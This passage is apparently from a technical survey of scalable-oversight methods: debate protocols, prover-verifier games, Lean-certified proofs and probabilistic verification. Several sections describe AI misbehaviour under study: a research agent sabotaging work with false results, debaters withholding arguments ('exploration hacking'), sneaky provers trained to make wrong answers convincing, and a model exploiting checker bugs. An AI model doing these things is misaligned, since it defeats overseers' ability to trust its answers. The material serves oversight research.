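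The same method shortens any other debate. After the debaters have finished, Alice writes out the calculation the judge would have performed on the transcript, and Bob looks for an error in it. A judge whose calculation takes m gates can then reach a verdict after reading log(m) + 3 bits. If m is polynomial in the length n of the input, this is O(log n), meaning at most a fixed multiple of log n. So O(log n) bits are enough for every problem that debate can efficiently decide. The paper also proves the converse, that debate can efficiently decide any problem for which O(log n) bits are enough. These problems form the class PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with a polynomial amount of advice that can depend on the input's length but not its content.

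A judge who reads k bits, choosing each one based on the earlier ones, has fewer than 2^k positions to choose from in total. If the answer can depend on any of a million input bits, the judge therefore has to read about 20 bits. Letting the judge toss coins saves at most about three bits.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues write in their conclusion that a judge needs only around 20 queries for an input of a million bits, however complex the problem. That figure is the minimum, and the number their protocol needs depends on the size of the judge's calculation. If the calculation takes a trillion gates, the square of the input length, the judge still reads only 43 bits, and doubling the number of gates adds just one more bit.

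However, the number of bits does not directly measure human effort. The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge that reasons in simple logical steps. The paper leaves open what happens when a step is a question about human values, or when the judge is a language model whose workings the debaters can't analyse.

### Sampling an argument instead of searching it

In doubly-efficient debate, Bob repeats all of Alice's work. This is impractical if Alice supports a claim with 99 sub-claims, each of those with another 99, and so on, because the fifth level alone has about 9.5 billion claims. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol in which Bob doesn't need to know which sub-claims are false, as long as the argument doesn't depend too heavily on any small group of them.

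In their example, a claim counts as true if most of the published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 are correct and support the claim. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers meet that condition, so Alice is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, his chance of finding a false sub-claim is at least 17/66, or about a quarter. If Alice says there are only 50 such papers, a single error is enough to reverse the conclusion, so Bob's chance may be as low as 1 in 50.

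Li and colleagues measure this with fractional block sensitivity. Each sub-claim gets a weight, and every set of errors that would reverse the conclusion must have a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest possible sum of all the weights under that condition. With 66 supporting papers, each paper gets a weight of 1/17, so the sensitivity is about 3.9. If Bob picks a sub-claim with probability proportional to its weight, his chance of hitting a false one is at least 1 divided by the sensitivity.

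| Alice's argument | Errors needed to reverse it | Sensitivity | Bob's minimum chance if the conclusion is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most papers support it: 99 of 99 | 50 | 2.0 | 51% |
| Most papers support it: 66 of 99 | 17 | 3.9 | 26% |
| Most papers support it: 50 of 99 | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| All 99 sub-claims must be true | 1 | 99 | 1% |

The protocol sets a limit ρ on the sensitivity. At each level, Alice divides the current claim into sub-claims and says which are true. She loses at once if these answers don't support the claim or if the sensitivity exceeds ρ. Otherwise, Bob picks a sub-claim at random in proportion to the weights, and the debate moves on to it. After d levels, a person judges the last sub-claim. If Alice's original claim was false and she doesn't lose at once, Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance at each level of picking a sub-claim she judged wrongly, so she loses the debate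 with a probability of at least 1/ρ^d.

With ρ = 4 and five levels, this probability is 1 in 1,024. About 4,700 debates, each ending in one human judgment, are enough to catch a false claim with 99% probability. That is a lot of human labour for one question, but far less than checking 9.5 billion claims.

Li and colleagues also prove that the protocol is instance-optimal, meaning that, apart from constant factors, no protocol that learns about human judgment only by asking questions can do better on the same argument. If every level has a sensitivity of at least ρ, Bob and the judge together need on the order of ρ^d questions, because with fewer they would probably miss some set of errors that reverses the conclusion. Doubly-efficient debate can reduce the judge's share to a single question, but Bob then has to work through the whole tree.

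Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and the guarantee holds for every question, whereas prover-estimator debate, an earlier method for the same class of problems, guarantees correct answers only on average. But the new protocol offers no savings on arguments in which every part must be right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues motivated doubly-efficient debate with contracts in which one misplaced comma can cost millions, and a contract of 1,000 clauses that must all be correct has a sensitivity of 1,000. Li and colleagues consider the restriction natural, because people should distrust an argument that depends on many fuzzy judgments and fails if any one is wrong.

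### From theorems to a safety case

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, has become one of the main supporters of debate. In its research agenda, it lists debate "among the most promising candidates" for scalable oversight, but says every existing protocol falls short in some way.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes how an AI company might use debate in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. The system is an AI agent that does research inside the company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. One copy of the agent answers researchers' questions but can't run code. Another works for about 12 hours at a time in a data centre with no outside connection, sends back a report, and is then reset.

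The company would have to defend four claims: that training has brought the agent close to the best possible play in the debate game, that an agent that plays this well rarely gives wrong answers, that continued training during use keeps the error rate low, and that a small share of errors can't cause a disaster in this setting. The argument doesn't require proof that the agent behaves well on every input, so it avoids the hardness results for network verification, but it works only where people can tolerate some mistakes. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody can yet make this case strongly.

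The case for debate relies on several assumptions built into the theorems, including that the debaters are about equally able. In the 2018 game, a false claim wins whenever the honest side can't find the refutation. Doubly-efficient debate works against a stronger opponent, but only because the honest side follows a procedure it can carry out. When arguments are open-ended, a dishonest debater may be able to construct an obfuscated argument, which has a flaw that neither side can find.

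The debaters must also compete in practice, not just under the rules. Both are often copies of one model, and that model might withhold a strong counterargument so that training never reinforces it. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking. They want evidence that the model isn't passing up substantial rewards in this way, but they admit that nobody yet knows how to get robust evidence. One of their ideas is to keep training one debater while the other stays fixed. If the fixed debater's reward hardly drops, its earlier wins probably didn't depend on its opponent withholding arguments.

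The guarantees also assume that one debater argues for the truth. Researchers can assign that role in experiments, but in training both debaters choose their own answers, so they will learn to be honest only if honesty wins debates. If both choose the same false answer, the judge hears no objection. In theory this won't last, because either debater could win by switching to the truth, but that will happen only if a debater learns to switch in training and the judge rewards it.

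The judge must also answer the last, smallest question correctly. Irving and colleagues worry about belief bias, people's tendency to judge an argument by whether they already agree with its conclusion. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, Bob may need premises that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't to refute it. They suggest using several judges, training judges, or identifying the questions people can't judge reliably. Buhl and colleagues limit their proposal to technical questions without value judgments, where they expect less systematic bias.

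## Training a model to give answers that a weaker verifier can check

Debate relies on a second model to find flaws in the first model's answer. Another approach trains a model to justify its answers in a form that a weaker verifier can check, like a certificate for a problem in NP. Some researchers use a neural network as the verifier and let it learn what a good justification looks like. Others use a fixed program that has been proved sound.

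### A game between a prover and a verifier

In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) train two networks on yes-or-no problems. The prover sends a message, and the weaker verifier reads it and gives a probability that the answer is "yes". The verifier's loss is the negative log of the probability it gave to the correct answer. The prover's loss is the negative log of the probability the verifier gave to "yes", even when the correct answer is "no". The two losses are therefore the same when the correct answer is "yes" and conflict when it is "no", so the verifier should learn to rely only on messages it can check.

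A simplified version of their smallest example has an input x that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The verifier can't see x and has to decide whether it is 1. The prover sees x and sends either a blank message or a proof. It can send the proof only if x is 1, just as false claims have no valid proofs. The table shows how often the verifier is right, followed by how often it answers "yes".

| Verifier's rule | Prover sends the proof when it can | Prover always sends a blank |
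|---|---|---|
| "Yes" only after a proof | right 100%, "yes" 50% | right 50%, "yes" 0% |
| Always "yes" | right 50%, "yes" 100% | right 50%, "yes" 100% |
| Always "no" | right 50%, "yes" 0% | right 50%, "yes" 0% |

The top left cell is the sound and complete protocol. Whether training should lead there depends on who moves first. Suppose the verifier commits to a rule and the prover then picks its best reply. The verifier is right in every case under the first rule, but in only half the cases under each of the other two, so it picks the first. This is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader chooses the best strategy given how the follower will respond. Anil and colleagues prove that if the verifier leads and sees the problem only after choosing its rule, the equilibria are exactly the sound and complete protocols.

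If the prover and verifier choose at the same time, the top left cell is still an equilibrium, but so is the bottom right one. There, the verifier always answers "no" and the prover sends only blanks, so the prover gains nothing by sending proofs instead and the verifier gains nothing by asking for them.

If the prover leads, it does best to reveal nothing. When every message is blank, the verifier can only give "yes" a probability of ½, and the prover's loss is about 0.69. If the prover instead sends every proof it can and the verifier gives the correct answer a probability of 99% each time, the prover's loss is 0.01 when x is 1 but 4.6 when x is 0, or 2.3 on average. Finally, a verifier that sees the problem before choosing its rule can pick "always yes" or "always no", whichever is right, without learning to check anything.

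Anil and colleagues also tried the game on images of 10 × 10 red and blue pixels, each containing one plus sign. The verifier had to decide whether the plus was blue but could look at only part of the image. The prover learned to send the coordinates of a blue plus if there was one, and otherwise those of the most convincing patch, which the verifier learned to reject. The researchers then froze the verifier and kept optimising the prover, and later the messages themselves, to fool it. The verifier still accepted every true claim and rejected about 99% or more of the false ones. In the same test, a verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover accepted every false claim.

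### Helpful and sneaky provers

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, applied the game to language models. Working at OpenAI, they used models from the GPT-4 family and grade-school mathematics problems with known answers. In each round, they trained a fresh copy of a small verifier on solutions from earlier provers to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. Then they trained one large model in two roles, set by its prompt. They rewarded the helpful prover for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and the sneaky prover for incorrect solutions that convinced it.

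For comparison, they trained a prover only to get the final answer right. Its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still correct. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds per solution, became slower and less accurate at judging them.

The contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately from round to round. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as those of the starting model, which had learned from human-written derivations, and many more were correct. Nobody had trained the prover on human judgments, so what made solutions checkable for a small model also helped people with limited time. The sneaky prover's errors became subtler over the rounds, and contractors caught fewer of them, though Kirchner and colleagues warn that this part of the study had design flaws.

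Training the prover to write checkable solutions made it less accurate, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the helpful prover solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for the model trained only for correctness.

Kim and Lee largely avoid this problem by using two models. They first train a solver for correctness alone, then freeze it and train a translator to rewrite its solutions in a checkable form without changing the answers. As before, a sneaky translator is trained to make wrong answers convincing. The results on 1,024 test problems were as follows.

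| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver plus translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover, trained much as in 2024 | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. But Kim and Lee used a small model from 2023 and ran no tests with people, so they haven't shown that the translations are as easy for humans to check as the 2024 solutions. They also note that their single prover couldn't reason before writing its proof, which may explain part of its poor result. Even when a translation helps someone check an answer, it may not describe how the solver found it.

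### Neural interactive proofs

In the games so far, the prover sends one message and the verifier decides. This limits them to problems in NP, and Hammond and Adam-Day show that even for these problems, equilibria no longer match valid proofs once the players may use a wider range of strategies. They propose a framework in which any number of provers and verifiers exchange messages over channels that only some of them can read. Earlier protocols, including debate and the Merlin-Arthur classifier, which uses two competing provers, are special cases of this framework.

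| Protocol | Provers | Exchange | Problems it can cover in theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of Anil and colleagues | 1 | one message, then a verdict | NP |
| Merlin-Arthur classifier | 2 | one step, then a verdict | MA (NP with a verifier that can toss coins) |
| Debate | 2 | many rounds | PSPACE |
| Neural interactive proof | 1 | many rounds | PSPACE |
| The same with separated provers | 2 | many rounds | NEXP |

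Their single-prover protocol also changes what the players optimise. The verifier minimises the sum of its error rates on the true claim and the false claim it handles worst. The prover tries to get the verifier to accept every true claim and at least one false one. If a verifier is always fooled by one faulty program in a thousand, its average error is low but its worst-case error is 100%. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that, if a valid proof system exists for a problem, the approximate equilibria of this game with the verifier leading are exactly the valid proof systems. But training on a finite set of examples normally reduces the average error, and it isn't guaranteed to find such an equilibrium. Adding an adversary that searches for the hardest inputs would bring training closer to the theory, but their experiments don't use one.

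They also describe zero-knowledge versions, in which the verifier learns only the answer. A company could use these to stop customers from copying its model through the justifications it gives.

In their first experiment, the verifier must decide whether two graphs with about ten points each are isomorphic, meaning identical apart from the labels on their points. A verifier too small to solve this alone can pick a random point in one graph and query a prover for the matching point in the other. The verifier learned to classify almost perfectly with the multi-round protocol, but the other protocols brought no gain. Hammond and Adam-Day attribute this mainly to the task. The single-message verifier can't send queries, and the method is harder to learn with two provers.

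The second experiment is closer to real oversight. GPT-4o, the prover, generated arguments about whether a Python program met a plain-language description, and the weaker GPT-4o-mini, the verifier, classified the program as correct or incorrect. Half the programs contained a subtle bug, typically a change of seven characters. After eight rounds of training both models on conversations that ended in a correct verdict, the multi-round protocols with one and two provers improved accuracy by about 11% over a verifier trained alone.

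This overstates the benefit of the conversations, because the baseline had a training problem. The verifier working alone rejected too many programs, and training it only on its own correct verdicts made this worse. When Hammond and Adam-Day sometimes replaced its guess with the true label, its accuracy rose sharply, while the interactive protocols' accuracy changed little on average. The change did improve every protocol on the programs that the verifier otherwise got wrong in all ten attempts. The verifier still got some programs wrong every time, so the trained systems did not meet the theorem's definition of a proof system. Hammond and Adam-Day write that their methods should not be understood as guaranteeing safety.

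### How far a learned verifier can be trusted

A learned verifier is trained against only some of the provers that could try to fool it. Kirchner and colleagues define soundness as rejecting every incorrect solution from any prover in the same family of models, but they could test only a few attacks. They froze the verifiers and trained new sneaky provers against them, using three different rewards. Until the fourth round, two of these attacks still worked against a verifier with a thousandth of the prover's training compute. Against a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute, no attack worked within 8,000 training steps after the initial round. The verifiers became harder to fool, but an attacker with more steps or a different method might still succeed.

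The relative size of the two models also matters. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, it was too weak and training became unstable. When the two had equal compute, the verifier didn't become more robust, perhaps because the sneaky prover could predict its mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that better settings would have helped, but the result makes it hard to predict how a verifier will cope with a much stronger prover.

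If the helpful and sneaky provers write in different styles, a verifier can also succeed in training by recognising the style instead of looking for errors. Kirchner and colleagues suspect this happened under one of their alternative rewards, which put playing the assigned role ahead of convincing the verifier. Such a verifier would be fooled by a dishonest prover that copied the helpful style.

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) accepts a model as a checker only if its chance of passing a false claim has a known limit, whatever strategy the prover uses. No one has such a limit for the learned verifiers described here. For some tasks, random checks provide one. Suppose a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts, but the schedule violates a tenth of the organiser's requirements. Checking 44 of the requirements at random will expose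 a violation with 99% probability, however persuasive the model is.

Zhang and colleagues also allow for human error, which limits how many checks are useful. If the organiser wrongly reports a conflict in 1% of checks, a perfect schedule has only a 64% chance of passing all 44.

### Models that prove their answers to a fixed program

In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train only the prover. The verifier is a program that people write for one task and prove sound against every possible prover, so training can't weaken its soundness. Training only affects how often the model convinces the verifier on inputs drawn from a given distribution. They call this rate the model's verifiability.

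Their example is the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Suppose a model answers 12 for 36 and 60, and gives the numbers 2 and −1 as its proof. The verifier checks that 12 divides both inputs and that 2 × 36 − 1 × 60 = 12. Any number that divides both 36 and 60 must also divide 12, so no larger common divisor exists. If the model had answered 6, no proof could pass, because adding and subtracting multiples of 36 and 60 gives only multiples of 12.

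The simplest training method, transcript learning, has the model imitate conversations that the verifier accepted. In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, the model writes its own proofs and learns from those that pass. This requires no example proofs, but the model must already succeed occasionally. Amit and colleagues trained a transformer with 6.3 million parameters on pairs of numbers up to 10,000.

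| Training | Correct answers | Answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript learning, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcripts with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The intermediate steps come from Euclid's algorithm, which produces the two numbers in the proof. Models trained on only the first few steps also proved answers for pairs that need more steps, so they had learned to do more than carry out those steps. Training with verifier feedback took about four million iterations, compared with 100,000 for training on the annotated transcripts.

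The first model in the table is almost always right, but its user can't tell which answers are wrong. With the last model, the user can rely on the 96% of answers that come with an accepted proof and treat the rest as unresolved. So poor training makes the system less useful, but it doesn't make an accepted answer less reliable.

Developers now widely train language models with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, which Amit and colleagues describe as an implementation of their feedback method. The guarantee carries over only if the checker is sound, and software tests, for example, can pass a faulty program. Each model that Amit and colleagues trained also handles only one task, with its own verifier.

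### A proof of 17 million lines

Mathematics has a fixed verifier that works for many tasks. In the Lean language, a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof against the rules of logic. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, lists the four-colour theorem and Fermat's Last Theorem among the results that people have formalised, meaning a computer has checked them down to the foundations of mathematics.

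On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis with 17 million lines of Lean. Reading the code at one line per second without stopping would take more than six months, but the proof was certified within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) bases its verdict on four findings: the formal statement of the hypothesis is right, the code compiles, the code proves exactly that statement, and several independent checkers accept the proof. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that one checker took about 28 minutes on the 61.6-gigabyte file and another took just over three.

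People had to judge only the first of these findings themselves. The formal statement, a single line, is that if the zeta function is 0 at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is ½. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described this statement more than a year earlier, so nobody could have adapted it to suit the proof. Experts had also vetted it as part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library, which defines the zeta function.

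A successful check means much less without a trusted statement. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) explains that AI-written code is strong evidence only after further tests, which nobody had yet done systematically for these papers. In a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes, the post adds that for about 38 of the 290 results with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper, and OpenAI had never claimed otherwise.

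*Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) identifies a related mismatch in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. The Lean proof doesn't follow the argument in the accompanying paper, so it can't show that the written argument is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen also prove that no algorithm can reliably resolve the ambiguities of ordinary mathematical language, a problem even harder than the halting problem. This doesn't weaken the Riemann certificate, because the certificate requires a faithful translation of only one sentence, which people wrote and checked themselves.

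The checker itself might also contain errors. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a series of bugs discovered in Lean's kernel and other checkers in 2026, as AI models became very good at finding them. Some people worried that a model might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem, though Breitner had not seen a model try this without being asked. In response, Breitner wrote con-leche, a checker that comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem if standard set theory is consistent. Con-leche was one of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof.

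DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, reject this way of establishing theorems. Two days before the Riemann proof appeared, they argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading, criticising and reusing its proof, and that unread machine proofs are "dead logical artifacts". They are right that a certificate doesn't explain why a theorem is true, but an overseer who only needs to know whether an answer is correct doesn't need that explanation. The people who certified the Riemann proof mainly scrutinised the statement and the checkers, not the argument. DeMillo and Lipton's objection about specification is harder to answer outside mathematics, because many tasks there have no vetted formal statement of what counts as a correct answer.

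## Probabilistic checking of one untrusted model

Lean's kernel had to process all 17 million lines of the Riemann proof. By contrast, a verifier that makes random choices can check a long computation while reading very little of it, if it accepts a small chance of error. It needs only one prover, which may be dishonest and have unlimited computing power. But most of this theory covers only computations with a complete mathematical description, and extending it to human judgment requires further assumptions.

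### How polynomials expose a single error

Suppose two computers each hold a list of a million numbers, and we need to check whether the lists are identical. Comparing a few random entries would probably miss a single difference. Instead, each computer treats its list as the coefficients of a polynomial and evaluates it at the same random point. They work modulo a prime of about 2 × 10^18, keeping only remainders after division by that prime. If the lists differ anywhere, the difference between the two polynomials is a nonzero polynomial of degree below a million, so it equals 0 at fewer than a million points. The chance that the two values agree is therefore less than one in a trillion.

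The sum-check protocol, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan devised around 1990, uses the same fact to check a sum with a huge number of terms. In a small example, the prover claims that the formula "x or y" has three satisfying assignments. The polynomial g(x, y) = x + y − xy is 0 if x and y are both 0, and is 1 for the other three assignments, so its four values should add up to 3. The prover and verifier do all arithmetic modulo 101.

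1. The prover sends a polynomial in X that should equal g(X, 0) + g(X, 1). The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed total.
2. The verifier picks a random number, here 5. The prover sends a polynomial in Y that should equal g(5, Y). The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1 add up to the value of the first polynomial at 5.
3. The verifier picks another random number, here 7, computes g(5, 7) without help, and compares it with the value of the second polynomial at 7.

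| | True claim: 3 | False claim: 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First polynomial | X + 1 | 2X + 1 |
| Its values at 0 and 1 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 + 3 = 4 |
| Its value at 5 | 6 | 11 |
| Second polynomial | 5 − 4Y | Y + 5 |
| Its values at 0 and 1 | 5 + 1 = 6 | 5 + 6 = 11 |
| Its value at 7 | −23, or 78 modulo 101 | 12 |
| g(5, 7) | 78 | 78 |

The false claim passes both addition checks but fails at the end. To claim a total of 4, the prover must send a first polynomial other than X + 1, and two different polynomials of degree 1 agree at most at one point. In each round, the false claim therefore becomes a true one with probability at most 1/101, or about 2% overall. With a prime near 2 × 10^18, the overall probability falls to about 10^−18.

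With n variables, the sum has 2^n terms, but the protocol takes only n rounds and the verifier still evaluates g only once. The protocol can therefore prove that a 3-SAT formula is unsatisfiable. Each clause "a or b or c" becomes 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c), and the product of all the clauses, summed over all assignments, equals the number of satisfying assignments. For 100 variables and 400 clauses, the prover sends at most 1,300 coefficients, and the verifier evaluates the 400 clauses at a single point instead of trying 10^30 assignments. The prime must be larger than 2^100 so that a nonzero count can't leave a remainder of 0. A false claim then passes with probability below 10^−26. If the count is 0, the 600-unit ReLU network that encodes the formula never reaches its forbidden output, so this is a short interactive proof that a network is safe. But the known ways of computing the prover's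 messages take on the order of 2^100 steps.

### Three theorems and a practical protocol

Theorists have extended these ideas into three theorems about what a weak verifier can check.

| Theorem | Source of the proof | What the verifier does | Problems covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| IP = PSPACE | one prover | asks random questions over many rounds | PSPACE |
| MIP = NEXP | several provers who can't communicate | questions them separately | NEXP |
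| PCP theorem | a written proof in a special format | reads a fixed number of randomly chosen bits | NP |

IP = PSPACE adds quantifiers to sum-check. If a and b are the values of a polynomial at x = 0 and x = 1, "for every x" becomes ab and "there exists an x" becomes 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), with extra steps to keep the degree low. In a multi-prover interactive proof (MIP), the provers may agree on a strategy in advance, but none can adapt an answer to the questions the others receive.

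The PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem implies that anyone can efficiently rewrite an NP claim as a 3-SAT formula that is satisfiable if the claim is true, while if the claim is false, every assignment violates at least a fixed share of the clauses. Håstad's stronger version, which Soltanalian used to study noise in a network's weights, allows a share of one tenth. The proof is an assignment of values to the formula's variables. A verifier who picks 44 clauses at random and reads the three values in each, 132 bits in total, catches a false claim with 99% probability, however long the proof is.

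MIT's lecture notes *SumCheck* (2026) describe a user who stores data on an untrusted platform, asks it to run a computation, and wants a short proof that it did. Wang's *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing Utilizing Low-degree Polynomials* (2025) explains that sum-check alone is unsuitable for general computations because the honest prover needs more than polynomial time. Doubly-efficient proofs address this by requiring the honest prover to run in polynomial time and the verifier to do much less work than that. The best-known example is GKR, the 2008 protocol of Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum.

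GKR divides a computation into layers of simple operations and encodes the values in each layer as a polynomial. Sum-check turns a claim about the output into a claim about the layer below, and so on down to the input, which the verifier can evaluate directly. The verifier's work grows with the number of inputs and layers, but only with a power of the logarithm of the number of operations. Checking a computation with a billion operations, 100 layers and a million inputs can therefore take less work than running it. The verifier saves little on a long chain of dependent steps, because such a chain has many layers.

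In 1992, Joe Kilian showed how to use cryptography to reduce the work of checking any NP claim. The prover writes out a PCP but sends only a fingerprint of it. It makes the fingerprint by hashing the entries in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until one short value is left. The verifier asks for a few random entries, and the prover supplies each with the hashes that link it to the fingerprint, about 30 hashes per entry for a proof with a billion entries. The prover can't change an entry afterwards unless it finds two inputs with the same hash. Such a protocol is called a succinct argument rather than a proof, because it is sound only against provers with limited computing power. Blockchains already use non-interactive versions, called SNARGs, though their soundness depends on cryptographic assumptions that AI-discovered algorithms have begun to test.

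### A correct run of a bad model

These protocols can show that a company ran the model it promised. *VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi and colleagues, 2026) applies them to reward models, which score other models' answers for use in training. A provider could secretly use a cheaper model or reuse an old score, so each score comes with a proof that ties it to the request and to a registered set of weights. For models with one to eight billion parameters and inputs of 128 to 1,024 tokens, producing the proof took 50 to 206 seconds and checking it took 2 to 5 seconds.

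These proofs can handle far larger networks than verification tools can, because each proof covers only one run. A proof doesn't show whether the reward model's score is any good, and Liao and colleagues state that they don't prove the model to be well trained, unbiased or aligned.

Neural networks use approximate arithmetic, but most proof systems use exact arithmetic modulo a prime, so the proof covers a run of a version of the model with rounded, rescaled numbers rather than the original. Liao and colleagues compared pairs of answers from the two versions and found that 93.5% to 99% of the pairs agreed.

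*Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for a fixed rounded version. It presents the first doubly-efficient proofs in which both the prover and the verifier compute approximately. The verifier always accepts the honest prover if its claimed output is within a small distance of the exact one, and with high probability rejects any prover whose claimed output is further away than a second, larger limit.

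Simply running sum-check with rounding doesn't work. Suppose every check tolerates an error of 0.01, and the prover has overstated a sum by 1. The prover can hide this by adding X to its first polynomial, which raises the sum of the polynomial's values at 0 and 1 by 1. If the verifier then picks a random real number r between −1 and 1, the error shrinks from 1 to |r|, which is almost never exactly 0 but can be small. The prover can repeat this in each round, and after five rounds the error is below the 0.01 tolerance about half the time.

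Das and colleagues take all random points from the unit circle in the complex plane, where they can bound how often a polynomial takes small values. They set the tolerances by working backwards from the input, so that a large error in the output stays above the tolerance at every later step with high probability. The number of digits needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers. Their circuits contain only additions and multiplications, so a network's ReLUs would first have to be replaced with polynomials or smaller circuits.

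### Why the theorems fail for human judgment

In the last step of the example, the verifier could compute g(5, 7), even though x and y stand for true or false, because g has a formula. If a person supplies the values of g instead, the verifier can ask only about real questions, which are strings of zeros and ones, and (5, 7) is not one of them. The proofs of IP = PSPACE and MIP = NEXP rely on points like (5, 7), and both theorems fail once the computation can query an arbitrary oracle.

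A better method can't fix this in general. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves that no succinct argument covers all computations that query a random oracle, which gives each query a random answer. This holds even if the argument uses interaction and only has to withstand provers with limited computing power.

The obstacle is clearest when the outcome depends on every answer. Suppose a procedure asks people a million yes-or-no questions and reports whether the number of "yes" answers is even. A prover can reverse the result by falsifying one answer. Every other step is correct, so the verifier can detect the lie only by asking that question. A verifier who asks 10,000 of the questions has a 1% chance of finding the lie, and must ask 990,000 for a 99% chance. Debate needs far fewer questions because an honest opponent can point to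 the false answer, which is how it reaches PSPACE even with an oracle.

### Spot checks on robust computations

Debate requires one side to be honest, but we may not know whether either model will be. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, July 2026) uses only one prover, but covers only computations that are ε-robust, meaning that changing at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers never changes the output. A false output then requires more than a fraction ε of the answers to be false, so random checks can find a false one.

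Their most economical protocol for this case has three steps.

1. The prover carries out the procedure, records every question and answer, and sends a hash fingerprint of the record.
2. The prover gives a succinct argument that the record matches the fingerprint and that, with these answers, the procedure leads to the claimed output.
3. The verifier picks random entries, has the prover reveal them, and puts those questions to the oracle. It rejects if any answer differs.

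The succinct argument rules out errors in the mechanical steps, so a cheating prover has to lie about the answers. If more than 5% of the answers must be false, checking one at random fails to find a lie with probability below 0.95. The probability that 90 such checks all fail is below 0.95^90, or just under 1%, so the verifier catches the prover about 99% of the time, regardless of the total number of answers.

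| Share of answers that must be false | Checks for a 99% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7 |
| 5% | 90 |
| 1% | 459 |
| 0.1% | 4,603 |
| 1 in a million | 990,000 out of a million |

This arithmetic assumes that the honest prover's answers match the oracle's exactly. A model that predicts people's answers with 99% accuracy would pass all 90 checks only 40% of the time. Allowing some mismatches solves this but requires more checks. If the verifier makes 400 checks and allows up to nine mismatches, it has a more than 99% chance of accepting the 99% accurate model and a more than 99% chance of rejecting a model with 5% false answers.

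Chen and colleagues also give a protocol that needs no cryptography and another for oracles that are low-degree polynomials. The table omits logarithmic factors.

| Setting | Provers it withstands | Questions to the oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Robust computation, no cryptography | any | about d/ε, if questions come in d rounds that depend on earlier answers |
| Robust computation, with cryptography | limited computing power | about 1/ε |
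| Low-degree oracle, with cryptography | limited computing power | 1 |

Without cryptography, the verifier's running time still grows with the total number of questions in the computation, even though it asks the oracle only a few of them. Most of its remaining work is communicating with the prover.

The verifier needs to ask a low-degree oracle only one question because, as in the comparison of two lists, a single error changes a polynomial at almost every point. The prover commits to a polynomial G that encodes all the questions and a polynomial F that encodes all the answers. The verifier picks a random point u and checks that F(u) is the oracle's answer to G(u). With a million questions and an oracle of degree 100, a false F agrees with the right answers at no more than 10^8 points. If there are 2^128 points to choose from, the chance of missing the error is below 10^−30. The check almost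 certainly catches even a single false answer, so the computation doesn't have to be robust.

But G(u) is usually not a real question, so the oracle has to answer nonsense queries consistently, which a person can't do. Chen and colleagues point out that one can extend any database to a low-degree polynomial, which would cover stored documents. Someone trusted would still have to evaluate the extension, and its value at a random point generally depends on every entry in the database.

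### Which tasks are robust

Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is natural when the oracle is a person. People make mistakes, so an output that would change if a few of their answers changed doesn't mean much. The argument is convincing for tasks that combine many judgments, such as deciding whether most studies support a claim, unless the majority is narrow.

It is less convincing for their own opening example, a legal contract in which every passage has to be right. The sampling debate of Li and colleagues also fails on such tasks. If a contract has 1,000 clauses, one false answer, or 0.1% of the total, is enough to hide a bad clause.

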